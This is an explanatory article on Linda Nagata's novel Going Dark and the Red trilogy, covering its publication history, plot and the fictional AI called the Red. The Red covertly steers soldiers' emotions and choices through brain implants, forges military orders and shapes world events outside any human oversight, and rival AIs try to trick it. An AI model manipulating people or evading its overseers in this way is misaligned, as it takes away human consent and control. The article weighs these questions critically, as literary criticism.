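# Linda Nagata's Going Dark and the Red, a Hidden AI That Steers Soldiers and World Affairs

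## What is Going Dark, and what happens in the two books before it?

*Going Dark* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Linda Nagata. Saga Press, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published it on 3 November 2015 as the third and last book of the Red trilogy, after *The Red: First Light* and *The Trials*. The trilogy is named after the Red, an artificial intelligence that has spread through the world's computer networks. Nobody admits to building it or fully knows its goals, but it covertly influences soldiers, military operations and politics. James Shelley, an American infantry officer, narrates the books. In *Going Dark*, the world believes Shelley is dead, and he leads a secret squad of other officially dead soldiers on missions the Red selects.

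The books are military science fiction set in the very near future. Nagata described *First Light* to the critic Andrew Liptak, in the interview *Mission Complete*, as "day-after-tomorrow fiction", with most of its technology extrapolated from real research. The three novels tell one continuous story, and the first two explain why the narrator of *Going Dark* has two robotic legs, a net of wires under his scalp, a former lover who thinks he is dead, and a deep distrust of the AI he works for.

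### Nagata's career and the publication of the trilogy

Nagata, born in 1960, published her first story in the magazine *Analog* in 1987, then four novels about nanotechnology with Bantam Spectra between 1995 and 1998. One of them, *The Bohr Maker*, won the Locus Award for best first novel, and her novella "Goddesses" later won a Nebula, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Nagata, Linda*. Two more novels followed, in 2001 and 2003. She then went ten years without publishing a science fiction novel for adults, and worked for a time as a programmer at a tiny web development company.

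Nagata's programming skills gave her a way to return to publishing. She told readers in a 2015 Reddit Q&A that an ebook is essentially a web document, and she knew how to make those. She also owned the rights to all six of her novels when self-publishing took off, because books in the 1990s often went out of print quickly and she routinely demanded the rights back at once. In November 2010 she reissued the nanotechnology novels through her own company, Mythic Island Press, which then published new work, including two fantasy novels.

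*First Light* grew out of "Through Your Eyes", a short story that *Asimov's* ran in 2013. Nagata had invented Shelley for the story, and after finishing it she kept wondering what happened to him next. She realized from the story's background that he would end up in the US Army. She sketched a few general ideas and started writing, noting her questions in the manuscript and researching most of them online later. She outlines loosely and revises as she goes, but she insists on having an ending before she starts, even if she doesn't end up using it. The novelist Judith Tarr edited the finished manuscript and returned it with more than 700 comments. Nagata says she was devastated and sometimes furious, but she acted on most of the comments, and the book grew by about 10,000 words.

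Mythic Island Press published *The Red: First Light* in March 2013, according to the copyright page transcribed in Author Wars' record for *The Red*. It was the first self-published novel nominated for the Nebula Award for best novel, which members of the American science fiction writers' association vote on. The other nominees included Neil Gaiman, Ann Leckie and Nicola Griffith, according to Barnes & Noble's article on *The Red*. Lightspeed's *Book Reviews* (2016), Liptak's column on the whole trilogy, dates the nomination to 2012, which cannot be right because the book came out in 2013.

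Despite the critical attention, Nagata wrote in *First "Official" Review* in August 2013 that as far as she knew no bookstore carried the book, and that her own publicity had not been enough. The sequel was due from Mythic Island Press in May 2014. That spring her longtime agent read *First Light* and asked to auction it together with the sequel and an unwritten third novel. Nagata agreed on condition that she could refuse any offer she disliked, and she held the sequel back when asked to during the auction. That September, Nagata (2014) announced in *An Offer I Couldn't Refuse* that Joe Monti, an editor at Saga Press, had bought all three. Her own edition of *First Light* went off sale until Saga's was ready.

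She had therefore sold *Going Dark* before writing it. She had not planned a series. *First Light* began as a stand-alone novel, and she started debating whether to add one or two more books only as it neared completion. She told Liptak that *Going Dark* was the most challenging of the three because it had to continue the story and end it meaningfully, without repeating the earlier books and "without going off the rails". She said science fiction writers are tempted to push events past plausibility into something almost spiritual. She wanted to stay with the reality of combat and its toll on a soldier, while still following the implications of the book's technology. She re-plotted constantly. In a May 2015 post about *Going Dark*, Nagata recalled finding an old email about her first plans for the novel and seeing how radically its direction had changed after the opening.

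Saga released the trilogy unusually quickly in 2015. *First Light*, lightly polished and retitled *The Red*, came out on 30 June, followed by *The Trials* on 18 August and *Going Dark* on 3 November. Nagata (2016) recalled in *One Year Anniversary* that the releases spanned six months, but they took just over four. Publishers usually start with a hardcover and an expensive ebook, then release a cheaper paperback a year later. Saga released each book in hardcover, mass-market paperback and ebook at the same time. This gave libraries a durable copy and ordinary readers an affordable one, but Nagata noted that the books missed the second round of publicity that a later paperback would have brought.

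Nagata kept the British rights to *Going Dark* and self-published the ebook there through Mythic Island Press. In *Going Dark: UK Edition*, Nagata (2015) announced the ebook on 4 November, one day after Saga's publication date. The trilogy sold poorly in the United States, and royalties never covered the advance. In *The breakout novel that wasn't*, Nagata (2025) reported that Saga had agreed early that year to return the rights. The Saga editions are now out of print, and Mythic Island Press sells the ebooks worldwide.

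### A world of permanent war

The trilogy is set in a near future where the United States is always fighting a small war somewhere, with no end in view. *First Light* opens at a fort in the Sahel, the belt of Africa just south of the Sahara. Shelley, who commands the fort, is lecturing a newly arrived sergeant on why these wars keep happening. The sergeant, Jayne Vasquez, will matter to him through all three books.

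In Shelley's version, defense contractors need a sizable war to stay in business, so when no natural one is coming, they hold a virtual meeting and invent one. They never put it in their own countries, because that would kill taxpayers. This time they have picked the Sahel, which has good open terrain and a local leader, Ahab Matugo, to serve as figurehead. A coin toss decides which foreign powers back which side. The Americans join late, and their only stake in the region is keeping the contractors' shareholders happy.

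Shelley is guessing, and he is being sarcastic, but the premise of the series largely supports him. Nagata told Liptak that in its America, the extremely wealthy control the government, and that they include contractors whose business model relies on war. The trilogy calls these people "dragons". They hold power over governments and can afford private space stations. Some also get hold of nuclear weapons, and much of the plot follows from that.

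Human soldiers still do the fighting because they cost less. Shelley says a combat robot costs ten million dollars and a fully qualified soldier 250,000. In *Someone to watch over us*, the critic James Nicoll (2015) was not sure he believed that, though he found the military technology more plausible than in older classics of the genre.

Shelley's soldiers form a linked combat squad, a small infantry unit whose members share a constant electronic connection. His squad has five members instead of the full nine. Each soldier wears a powered exoskeleton, nicknamed a "dead sister" because its struts look like human bones. It can carry a heavy pack and walk a dead soldier's body back to safety. A drone called an angel flies overhead. The helmet connects each soldier to rifle, drone, squadmates and Guidance, the remote command center. Shelley's handler there, a woman he knows as Delphi, helps him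 watch and listen.

The equipment in the soldiers' own bodies matters more for *Going Dark*. The overlay is a display that sits in the eyes like contact lenses. It shows icons and data over whatever the wearer is looking at, and the wearer operates it by gaze or speech. Shelley's comes with tiny audio buds in his ears and an antenna tattooed as a gold line along his jaw. In *First Light*, his only permitted link from the war zone is to Guidance, which receives everything he sees and hears. By *Going Dark*, every member of his squad has an overlay.

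The skullnet is a mesh of fine wires under the scalp, run by a simple AI, that monitors and regulates brain activity. The squad at the start of *First Light* wears a skullcap under the helmet instead. An early scene in Nagata's *Going Dark* shows how the skullnet works with the overlay. Shelley, aboard a submarine with his squad asleep, mutters an order to send a wakeup call. The signal reaches each soldier's overlay, which passes it to the skullnet, and the skullnet's AI starts a waking routine. The soldiers all wake at the same instant and are up and alert within ten seconds. The skullnet also regulates mood, which soldiers call the "emo drip". Shelley comes to depend on it to level out his darkest states, as Stefan Raets observed in *Apocalypse Squad* (2015), his review of *The Trials* for Reactor.

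### The Red: First Light

Shelley protested against the wars, the government prosecuted him, and he took a plea bargain that put him in the army instead of prison. He turns out to be a good soldier. In nine months at the fort he has not lost anyone under his command, helped by hunches that warn him of danger before anyone has seen it. Matthew Ransom, one of his men, explains this to the new sergeant by saying that God whispers in Shelley's ear and that Shelley is King David.

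Then an attack blows off both of Shelley's legs, even though he seems to have sensed it coming. The army enrolls him in an experimental program, gives him robotic legs and assigns him to a specialized unit. His superiors also investigate his hunches and find that something has subverted his implants and is sending him messages he isn't consciously aware of. They trace it to software somewhere in the cloud that seems to make plans and carry them out. This software is the Red, and it uses other people besides Shelley.

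Others have noticed the Red too. A dragon named Thelma Sheridan tries to kill it by destroying the machines it runs on, and has nuclear bombs set off at data centers in several American cities. The attack, which becomes known as Coma Day, kills tens of thousands of people, cripples communications and wrecks the economy, but the Red survives.

Coma Day affects the rest of the trilogy, and it is why some of the people in *Going Dark* end up following Shelley. Pia Fadul was stationed in the Sahel when the bombs went off. Her unit went nine days without supplies or reinforcements before insurgents overran it, and the official record lists no survivors. Thomas Dunahee worked in banking until Coma Day killed his family in Seattle, and he enlisted once the army began recruiting again.

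Shelley and his unit are convinced that corruption in their own chain of command has left them no lawful way to get justice against Sheridan, who is wealthy and well connected. With a private firm as sponsor, they carry out an unauthorized mission called First Light. They kidnap her and deliver her to a court abroad, and seven of them come home alive.

### The Trials

The second book begins five months after the seven return, as they face a court-martial in a federal courthouse in Washington. Journalists have named them the Apocalypse Squad. They hope to use the trial to expose what drove them to act, even if they lose their freedom. Nagata had never written a trial and worked from the government's *Manual for Courts-Martial* and transcripts of the trial, then in progress, of Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who leaked classified files to WikiLeaks.

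Much of the public regards the squad as heroes. Others, as Reactor noted, see linked soldiers almost as automata under central control, a view that is hard to reconcile with Shelley's own account of grief and trauma. After the court-martial, the president pardons them all, with public opinion overwhelmingly on their side. Shelley leaves the army and goes to New York, where he meets Delphi in person and they become lovers.

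The country around them has not recovered. Offices and parking lots stand empty while the very rich build space stations. Rumors of the Red have reached the public, and assassins come after Shelley, who can apparently no longer count on the Red's protection, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Trials*. He learns that other billionaires still have nuclear devices. He and his old squad reunite to work for the firm that had sponsored First Light, hunting for the remaining warheads across the United States and then across the Atlantic. The hunt for the last one takes Shelley into orbit. In Lightspeed, Liptak read the two novels as the story of a man chosen to make the world safer one nuclear weapon at a time, though whether Shelley has any say in this remains in question throughout the books.

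On that last mission his space plane is destroyed in flight (Nicoll, 2016, *A Thief in the Night*), and he lets everyone believe he is dead, including Delphi and Vasquez. When *Going Dark* opens eighteen months later, he is twenty-five and a captain in a unit that appears in no army record, living on a fortune stolen from a mad billionaire.

His lectures have changed as well. The war he described to Vasquez in the Sahel was a fraud, but it had two sides. He now describes to his lieutenant a war he calls nonlinear, in which people fight through money, media and computer networks as well as with weapons, and an ally this year may be the enemy next year. The lieutenant, whose mother is Canadian, is having trouble with the idea because their next target is Canadian too.

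## How does the Red steer soldiers and world affairs?

The Red picked the Canadian target that bothers Shelley's lieutenant, Ray Logan, which is an oil-drilling platform in the Arctic Ocean. A US Navy submarine takes the squad there under the winter ice on orders that look genuine, and nobody aboard knows what the soldiers will find. Within a day, eleven scientists and technicians are dead and four countries have sent up fighter jets.

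### A squad that officially doesn't exist

Shelley commands ETM Strike Squad 7-1, a linked combat squad of eight. ETM stands for Existential Threat Management, and an existential threat in the novel is a danger that could end civilization or wipe out humanity. Major William Kanoa led the squad until a spinal injury took him out of the field, and he now guides it remotely as Shelley's handler. He passes on information from two civilian intelligence analysts, each of whom has a powerful AI that can use surveillance sources the Red provides.

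All the soldiers are officially dead. Kanoa pulled Shelley out of the Pacific on the night his space plane broke up, then offered him a place in the unit. The others also had reasons to join. Rosanna Roman, the squad's best shot, came under an artillery barrage in Korea on Coma Day and spent seven months in a hospital before her official death. Carl Escamilla was guarding a military facility during the riots that followed Coma Day, and his former commander is reportedly facing charges over the shooting of twenty-seven civilians who had taken refuge there. Logan warned his superiors in Bolivia that the intelligence for a raid was wrong. The local unit he was accompanying broke down the door, found children and opened fire anyway. Shelley thinks that preventing the next catastrophe might make what they have all seen worthwhile, but he isn't sure. The Red relies on that motive, because nobody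 joins for pay or promotion.

The squad hides inside the army by pretending to belong to it. It lives in Texas at an officially closed training center, the one where Shelley learned to use his robotic legs. Forged orders, false identities and a secret budget keep any auditor from seeing enough to work out the truth. The submarine's crew don't need to know the truth either, because they receive a convincing order and carry it out. Shelley expects them to have decided among themselves that their passengers are patriots on a black operation who have all been reported dead, and he admits that nearly all of that story is true.

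Shelley's idea of nonlinear war helps explain why an AI in the world's networks has so much power. The review *Going Dark by Linda Nagata* explains that the sides in such a war are factions rather than nations. They fight through many channels at once, and pressure in any of them can crash an economy or start a battle. Most of those channels run on computers, which the Red can often get into.

The Red can't get into the drilling platform Deep Winter Sigil because the security around its laboratories is too tight. In mid-October the platform halved its technical staff, locked down its communications and hired mercenaries as guards. The squad assumes that a secret so well kept is dangerous, so the plan is to break in and find out what it is. The soldiers call this a look-and-see mission. They have done two others in recent months, and both turned up illegal drug labs. Shelley suspects that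 the Red is hunting for one particular operation and doesn't know where it is.

Minutes before the squad leaves the submarine, its newest recruit, Alex Tran, jokes that with the Red on their side they are superheroes and can't lose. Shelley is furious and tells him, "Never fucking trust the Red." He says it makes mistakes, doesn't know everything, and cares only so much about what happens to them. Tran objects that the squad couldn't operate without it, and that it came through for them on their last mission. Shelley replies, "If the Red could control the situation, why send us in at all?"

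If the Red fully controlled the platform, it could read the files and lock the doors without sending anyone onto the ice. It needs soldiers for the places it can't reach through a network, which are also the places where it is least able to help them, so being sent is a reason to expect no rescue. Tran has a point too, since without the Red they would have no submarine to take them to the ice.

### Palehorse Keep

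The mission, code-named Palehorse Keep, begins on 23 December in total darkness, at 39 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. The submarine surfaces through the ice, drops the squad five kilometers from the platform and leaves. The squad finds an unexpected helicopter on the landing pad, which Shelley thinks the Red should not have missed. Kanoa finds a flight plan for a supply run, and they keep going. Then they trip a field of sensors, a mercenary's rocket brings down their drone, and the raid turns into a gunfight. Three of the squad are wounded, and one of them, Bradley Julian, may not survive unless they can fly him out soon.

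The mercenaries' commander, Vincent Glover, abandons two of his men on the ice and takes off in a helicopter. Shelley is suddenly certain that he has to stop the helicopter. Kanoa reminds him that the pilot is a civilian, but Shelley stands up on an iceberg, in full view of anyone left on the platform, and fires until the engine trails smoke.

Inside the platform, the squad finds eleven of the twelve staff shot dead and a laboratory refrigerator blown open from within. The twelfth, a microbiologist named Toni Parris, is missing. Shelley and Kanoa conclude that Glover has escaped with a biological weapon. Leaving the wounded on the platform, Shelley and four others run fourteen kilometers across the ice to where the helicopter came down. Glover has shot the pilot and is heading on foot for a private research station. They overtake him, kill him and his two remaining men, and recover Parris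 and a case of microbes.

Parris is horrified when Shelley asks how many people the microbes will kill. She has been bioprospecting, or searching living things for something valuable. Most bacteria from the seafloor won't grow in a laboratory, so automated pods on the seabed grow them there, test them and read their DNA. On the platform, her team made synthetic copies of the genes and put them into hardier microbes. Simulations suggested a treatment for several degenerative brain diseases, potentially worth billions. Nobody was sure whose law applied that far out at sea, so she could skip the wait for permits and get ahead of Chinese and Russian competitors. Glover planned to steal the strain for a buyer.

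Kanoa's analysis of her voice and pupils indicates that she is telling the truth. Some reviews describe the raid imprecisely. The Barnes & Noble article *The Red Trilogy Offers a Thrilling Hybrid of Military Action* calls the target a bioweapon lab, which is what the squad wrongly believed. Publishers Weekly's review of *Going Dark* reported that the raid found no evidence of illegal activity, although the woman admits sidestepping the rules. The drug developers had kept secrets, just as the criminals in the drug labs had. Shelley concludes that the squad's arrival set off the massacre, and that only money had ever been at stake.

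The plan for getting home has also failed. The pilot, Jason Okamoto, was supposed to be waiting over the horizon in a small tiltrotor, but he is stuck at a listening station on Ellesmere Island, where the official in charge doubts his credentials and won't refuel him. Nobody had arranged another source of fuel. Shelley had lectured Tran about not counting on the Red, and he realizes that he has done the same thing himself.

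Kanoa sends Shelley on to the research station, Tuvalu, to leave Parris there and take its helicopter. Jayne Vasquez is waiting in the hangar. She has bought into a private, one-way expedition to Mars, far from the Red. Delphi, who went into business with her, has never believed that Shelley was dead and has been looking for him. Vasquez begs him to stay and have the wires taken out of his head. He tells her that going to Mars is suicide, warns her that if she is too secretive, someone like him will kick in her door, and takes the helicopter.

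Shelley is sure that the Red arranged this meeting, but it also has an ordinary explanation. The station was deliberately set up near the platform under an agreement to help each other in emergencies, so anyone in trouble at the platform would head for the station. Shelley has no way to tell which explanation is right.

A Chinese fighter attacks the soldiers' helicopter on the flight back to the platform. They jump out just before a missile destroys it. Shelley survives the second pass by plunging into open water and hanging from the edge of the ice by the hooks on his exoskeleton. Then other jets, which he takes to be Canadian, chase the fighter away. This is a good example of nonlinear war, since Canada has apparently just rescued the people who raided a Canadian platform. Okamoto's order finally goes through, and he picks up the squad. On the way home he tells Shelley that China, Canada,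 Denmark and Russia have all sent up fighters, and that the air war over the Arctic is growing.

The Red may have helped cause this war. It pushed Shelley to shoot at Glover, which left Glover stranded. By Parris's account, after the damaged helicopter came down, Glover phoned his buyers, who she thinks were Chinese. They cut him off, and the fighter appeared some hours later. In the summary on her website, Nagata blames the Red's "increasingly erratic behavior" for igniting an accidental war.

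### What the Red can do, and where it fails

Shelley's soldiers get no explanation with their targets, so they can't tell a well-founded mission from a guess. The intelligence they get afterward is useful but patchy. A blurry thermal image from a survey satellite led them to the downed helicopter, but they had to wait more than two hours for a sharper one. That image showed both Glover's party and the squad, so Glover could have set an ambush if he had seen it. Something normally edits Shelley's soldiers out of satellite images automatically. Kanoa could only suggest that this hadn't happened because the Red's resources were busy elsewhere.

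A forged order works only if people believe it. The Red managed to get a unit onto a nuclear submarine, which Shelley says is much harder than persuading a remote outpost to refuel a plane, yet the refueling order failed at first because one official was suspicious. When it did go through, Kanoa explained that the fighter attack had "forced the Red to revisit this mission". The Red seems to have turned its attention elsewhere and come back only when the situation got much worse, after Julian had been lying on the platform for hours with a stomach wound.

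The Red also seems to interfere with ordinary business on a much larger scale. Arctic drilling projects suffer from failed software, defective equipment and missing deliveries, as well as piracy and terrorism. The family of one mercenary thinks the region is cursed. But when an oil well blew out the previous summer, crews arrived promptly with equipment and sealed it within seventy-two hours. Shelley takes this as strong evidence that the Red wants to preserve the Arctic and discourage development. If so, it can hold back an industry without soldiers, just by deciding which shipments arrive on time. The drilling continues, though, because the dragons, as Shelley puts it, can still smell money.

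The Red acts on the soldiers most directly through the skullnet. They call it "operating" when the Red gets inside their heads and makes them feel what needs to be done. When Glover's helicopter was about to leave, an icon in Shelley's display lit up, showing a surge of activity in the skullnet. He felt certain, without words or reasons, that he had to stop the helicopter, and then completely confident that he would hit it. After he fired, the icon faded and so did his confidence, and he shook at how exposed he was. He would like to believe that the Red had first calculated that he was fairly safe, but he doesn't.

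In this scene, the Red changes what Shelley wants. He overrules Kanoa's objection and takes the shot eagerly, even though he knows at the time that the Red is influencing him. This is stranger than the Barnes & Noble reviewer's claim that the Red forces Shelley to do things against his will.

The icon is not much of a safeguard either, because it also lights up when the skullnet's own AI does its normal work, such as calming Shelley after a hatch slams behind him or easing his pain on the long run. The unit's medical staff may also influence him. When Kanoa mentions adjusting his settings, Shelley asks whether they do that to the soldiers and change who they are. Kanoa tells him to concentrate on the mission. Publishers Weekly noted that Shelley worries more and more about whether he controls his own impulses.

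Feelings are also a poor way to send information. Just before the fighter attack, the whole squad had a premonition of death and started asking each other what it meant. They found out from Kanoa's radar report, ninety seconds before the plane came within missile range. And the Red can send feelings only to people with the right equipment, which rules out Okamoto, who has no implant, and Vasquez, who has given up her skullcap.

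### Exposure and a return to the army

After the Arctic disaster, someone gives the squad away. Nicoll blames a disgruntled member of 7-1. In Goodreads reviews of the novel, Michael Hicks blames a traitor and Michael Burnam-Fink blames "their intel contractor". All three would be right if the culprit is one of the two civilian analysts, who belong to the unit but aren't soldiers. The squad's cover relied on outsiders not piecing together the facts, so it offered little protection against someone who already knew them.

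The US Army takes the squad back under its command by force but doesn't disband it, because the new commanders need these soldiers. What they tell Shelley begins to explain the recent failures. He now has human superiors with their own plans, while the Red can still get into his head. The reader Tim Hicks observed that operations keep going smoothly until they suddenly go wrong. It isn't clear whether the Red, another AI or a higher-ranking officer is to blame. The squad has to work out whom it should be loyal to and why.

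The later missions grow more dangerous and take the squad to the Middle East, according to Lightspeed. A cheerful Russian arms dealer becomes an unlikely ally. The last operation reminded Charles, a Goodreads reviewer, of *Black Hawk Down*, the story of a US raid in Somalia that went badly wrong.

Shelley almost certainly doesn't go into space in this book. In the publisher's blurb, his missions "eventually take him into orbit", but Michael Hicks found the story "strictly Earthbound". The opening chapters support Hicks, because in them Shelley looks back on the short trip into orbit he took at the end of *The Trials*. In the blurb, Shelley is also a sniper, but that is Roman's job. The blurb may reflect an early plan for the novel, since Nagata changed the plot so much while writing it.

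### Rival AIs and attempts to control the Red

Before the raid on the platform, Shelley has begun to suspect that the Red isn't a single being. He thinks it may have several aspects that don't always work together, which would explain how it could send a squad to the Arctic and then fail to get it home. He keeps this suspicion from his soldiers. Publishers Weekly suggests that the Red is possibly just erratic, or that other AIs have evolved with aims of their own.

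The later chapters point to real opponents. Nicoll described a campaign of murder and sabotage that would give power to a tiny minority and do enormous harm to everyone else, and hinted that the culprit is a thing rather than a person. Michael Hicks wrote of several rogue AIs that have competing ideologies and may be offshoots of the Red.

Various powers also try to influence the Red through smaller, local AIs, according to another Goodreads reader. As Tim Hicks understood it, these AIs have worked out that the Red exists and can be tricked. In Lightspeed, Liptak concluded that the Red can be fooled, manipulated and ultimately controlled, and that some people want to take it over to rule the world.

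In *First Light*, Thelma Sheridan tried to destroy the Red with bombs. Someone who misled it instead could use everything it can reach, including its soldiers. The squad could not easily notice, because it already receives targets without reasons, and a false certainty would presumably feel the same as any other.

### How the story ends

Professional critics give little detail about the ending, so this account relies mostly on readers' reviews. The fullest is by Charles on Goodreads. He says the turning point comes when Shelley realizes that he has lost his free will. Shelley then quits the Red and ends up on a beach with "the girl", presumably Delphi, at least for the time being. Another reader, Bradley, describes Shelley as "locked-down" by the end, which is hard to reconcile with the beach unless it means only that he is out of the fight. Liptak's remark that Shelley finishes the book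 almost ready to die for his beliefs, "but not quite", is consistent with his walking away. The Red is still at large when the book ends.

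## Is the Red benevolent?

Readers disagree about what Shelley walked away from, and at least one seems to contradict himself. On Goodreads, Charles calls the Red benevolent, then names it as the book's antagonist, then lists it among the threats to humanity that remain at the end. All three descriptions can be true, because "benevolent" combines four questions: whether the Red has good aims, whether it does more good than harm regardless of its aims, whether it cares about the people it uses, and whether it has the right to run their lives or anyone else's. The Red might have good aims and do more good than harm without caring about the people it uses, and even if it did care about them, it might not have the right to run anyone's life.

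Nagata's characters tend to argue about the Red's aims and its usefulness to them at the same time. When Shelley tells Tran that the Red "is not on the side of the angels", he means partly that its aims may not be good and partly that it won't do much for the squad.

### What the Red is trying to do

Nobody in the novels can ask the Red what it wants, so people infer its aims from its targets, which are mostly reassuring. Shelley spends much of *The Trials* hunting stolen nuclear warheads, and in *Going Dark* his squad looks for plagues and anything else that could end civilization. Publishers Weekly describes the Red as "apparently dedicated to avoiding nuclear war", and Nicoll thought it was also working to curb oligarchy. These aims overlap because the private owners of nuclear bombs are oligarchs, known as dragons.

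The Red's apparent campaign against Arctic drilling suggests a broader benevolence. Shelley expects the oil to bring blowouts, wrecked tankers and more carbon in an atmosphere that is already causing worse storms and heat every year. In Lightspeed, Liptak read the trilogy as mainly about humanity sacrificing its long-term survival for short-term wealth and power. An AI that made this harder would be helping people, even if they didn't want its help.

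The same evidence fits a selfish motive. The Red lives in the world's computers, so a nuclear war that destroyed civilization would probably destroy it too. Michael Burnam-Fink describes Shelley's squad as responding to threats to the Red's own existence as well as to world security. An AI that cared only about surviving would hunt for warheads just as hard as one that loved humanity. To tell the two motives apart, Shelley would need to see the Red protect people to its own disadvantage. Its apparent protection of the Arctic comes closest, because the Red has no obvious need for a clean ocean, but Shelley has only inferred that protection.

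### What its actions lead to

The case for the Red is strongest in the first two books. Nicoll wrote that Shelley's hunches in the Sahel kept his soldiers alive, "if not always in one piece". Recovering even one warhead could prevent another Coma Day.

The results are much worse in *Going Dark*. None of the squad's three look-and-see missions has found an existential threat, and the one in the Arctic led to a massacre and an air war. Nicoll observed that the squad, which was meant to contain existential threats, may have become one.

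This comparison is arguably unfair to the Red, because people can count the deaths from a raid on the wrong target but not the catastrophes that the Red prevents. That also means nobody can check the Red's successes. Shelley treats a wasted raid as the ordinary risk of a look-and-see mission, but he agreed to take that risk and the people on the platform didn't.

The publisher's blurb suggests a different defense. It describes missions that steer history away from existential threats without making the world more orderly, because human potential can thrive only in "managed chaos". On this view, the Red removes the few dangers that humanity couldn't recover from and otherwise leaves people free to compete, experiment and fight. This would be a more attractive aim than perfect order, which an AI could probably achieve only by controlling everyone. It would also explain why the Red lets so many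 small wars continue.

The blurb's phrase "managed chaos" can excuse nearly anything, since a successful mission counts as management and one that starts an air war counts as chaos. The Arctic raid doesn't look managed at all. Lightspeed describes the squad as starting the war by accident, and a conflict among nuclear powers is exactly what the Red is supposed to prevent. The blurb is also not very reliable, since it mentions a trip into orbit that the novel doesn't seem to contain. Even if the phrase describes the Red's plan accurately, the people living in the chaos have no say in how much of it there should be.

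### Whether it cares about its soldiers

The Red usually looks after Shelley when it has a use for him, and Publishers Weekly noted that its protection apparently ends once he becomes a civilian. It risks his life even while it is using him. After he shoots at Glover's helicopter, he concludes that the Red put the shot ahead of his safety. Later, when no plane is coming for the squad, he complains to Kanoa that the Red seems to have abandoned them because the mission didn't go as expected.

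The best evidence that the Red cares about the soldiers is the premonition that the whole squad receives before the Chinese fighter attacks. By then there is nothing left to gain from the mission except their survival. But the Red would also want to keep trained soldiers with working implants, so the warning doesn't prove that it cares about them. Shelley thinks, "God's favorite toy, maybe," when Vasquez tells him that he is still God's favorite.

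Several reviewers compare the soldiers to pieces in a game. Sorcered, writing in Romanian on Goodreads, liked that Shelley stops seeing the Red as a kindly God and starts to see it as a player willing to sacrifice its pieces. Another Goodreads reader decided that the Red isn't evil, but will sacrifice a few people for what is "possibly" the greater good. Human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths, and that doesn't make them heartless. But the Red doesn't give Shelley's soldiers the explanation they could ask of a human commander, and no court could try it for throwing lives away, as a court could try a commander.

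### Whether the soldiers' loyalty proves anything

The people who know the Red best are willing to risk their lives for it, and Lightspeed noted that they believe in its work firmly enough to abandon the people they love. This seems to count in the Red's favor, since the trust of experienced people is normally some evidence that a leader deserves it.

The skullnet weakens this argument. Trust is evidence of goodness only if a good leader is more likely to receive it than a bad one. If the Red can use the skullnet to produce trust whenever it likes, the soldiers would trust a bad Red about as readily as a good one, so their trust is almost no evidence that it is good. Nicoll made a related point as a joke, comparing the squad to comic-book heroes who take orders from a mysterious mentor, then adding that the same is true of supervillains and of cultists who follow a mad, hungry god.

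The Red may not be able to produce lasting trust, though. In the Arctic it sends the soldiers feelings that push them toward a particular act or warn them of a particular danger, and these feelings fade quickly. Tran, who has just joined the squad, trusts the Red most, and his faith seems to come from superhero stories and from what Logan has told him about an earlier mission. If the Red were making its soldiers devoted, Shelley should be the most devoted, because he has had it in his head for years, but he is far more suspicious than Tran.

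Shelley's warning, "Never fucking trust the Red," therefore shows only that the Red either can't remove every doubt about itself or doesn't bother to. He may still be under its influence. He leads the squad out onto the ice despite the warning, so the Red gets what it wants without his trust. His doubts also make the squad more useful, because soldiers who don't expect rescue plan more carefully. And he doubts the Red's reliability much more than he doubts the cause. When Vasquez asks why he never came home, he says that he is fighting "a war against Armageddon" and that nobody goes home from that.

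Shelley tries to keep track of which feelings are his. On the flight back from the research station, he is worrying about Vasquez and Delphi going to Mars when his skullnet icon lights up, and he notices "manufactured anxiety" drowning out his "homegrown fears". He can notice a sudden change like this, but if someone slowly altered his normal state, he would have nothing to compare it with, and the new state would feel like his own personality. He has already asked Kanoa whether this happens, and Kanoa avoided the question.

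Vasquez offers him a better test when she asks him to stay and have the skullnet wires removed. He could then find out whether he still believed in the missions. He refuses, but the wires are still in his head when he decides. When she asks whether someone sent him to talk her out of going to Mars, he feels "a resonance of truth" in the question, very much like the wordless certainty he feels when the Red is operating him.

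The soldiers did choose to join, though Shelley sometimes finds it hard to forgive Kanoa for giving him the choice. Minutes before the raid, Shelley invites Tran to stay behind if he can't accept the risk. But agreeing to join a squad doesn't mean agreeing to every later change in what you want. A surgical patient can consent in advance because the surgeon explains the operation, but nobody can tell these soldiers what the Red will make them feel. Shelley also hadn't agreed to any of this when it began in *First Light*.

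A blogger's review of the second and third books, *The Trials (The Red #2) and Going Dark (The Red #3)*, called the story "an ode to the Stockholm Syndrome", in which hostages become attached to their captors. The reviewer says people repeatedly coerce Shelley into missions that seem senseless at first, and he later persuades himself that they were necessary and even his duty. Shelley volunteers in *Going Dark*, so "coerced" is too strong for that book. But he does sometimes decide first and find his reasons later, as he did with the helicopter.

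In its blurb for *The Trials*, the publisher asks whether Shelley's choices are his own or the Red's, and whether the answer matters with millions of lives at stake. It may not matter to the people he saves, who are alive whoever made the decision, but it matters a great deal to anyone relying on Shelley's judgment that the mission was right, because that judgment may also have come from the Red.

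His departure at the end is better evidence about the Red than his loyalty or his complaints. The Red loses an experienced soldier when he leaves, which suggests that its control has limits, unless it had no further use for him and let him go.

### What the Red might be

Nagata discusses the Red's nature most directly in a short story, "National Security Council". A couple of years before she posted it, someone preparing a strategy paper on future risks and possible changes in government invited several writers to contribute fictional vignettes. Nagata was asked for one set in the world of the Red and about the National Security Council, the US president's main forum for security policy. The project was never published, and after the rights came back to her, Nagata (2019) published the story on her blog in *A Vignette From the Story World of The Red*.

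The story takes place after Coma Day, at an emergency meeting in the White House. The engineer who built the Coma Day bombs was being held in a secret, high-security detention facility. A known dissident walked in, murdered him in an interrogation room and then apparently committed suicide. The president wants to know how this could happen and whether the nuclear arsenal is just as vulnerable. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, calls the killing another "anomaly", his tactful word for the Red.

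The president asks whether she is supposed to believe in "self-aware cyber ghosts". The ethicist who advises her replies that the Red doesn't need to be self-aware, and that according to most theories it probably isn't. Complex algorithms that adapt to their surroundings could explain everything it has done. The chairman adds that it seeks goals. Similarly, a chess program works toward checkmate without knowing that it is playing. In *SF Signal Interview & Storybundle*, Nagata (2015) had already complained about the standard science fiction program that becomes self-aware and starts acting like a human.

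If the ethicist is right, the Red can have aims, and people can judge whether those aims are good. Its warnings would save its soldiers whether or not it cares about them, but asking whether it cares may be a mistake, because it may not be conscious.

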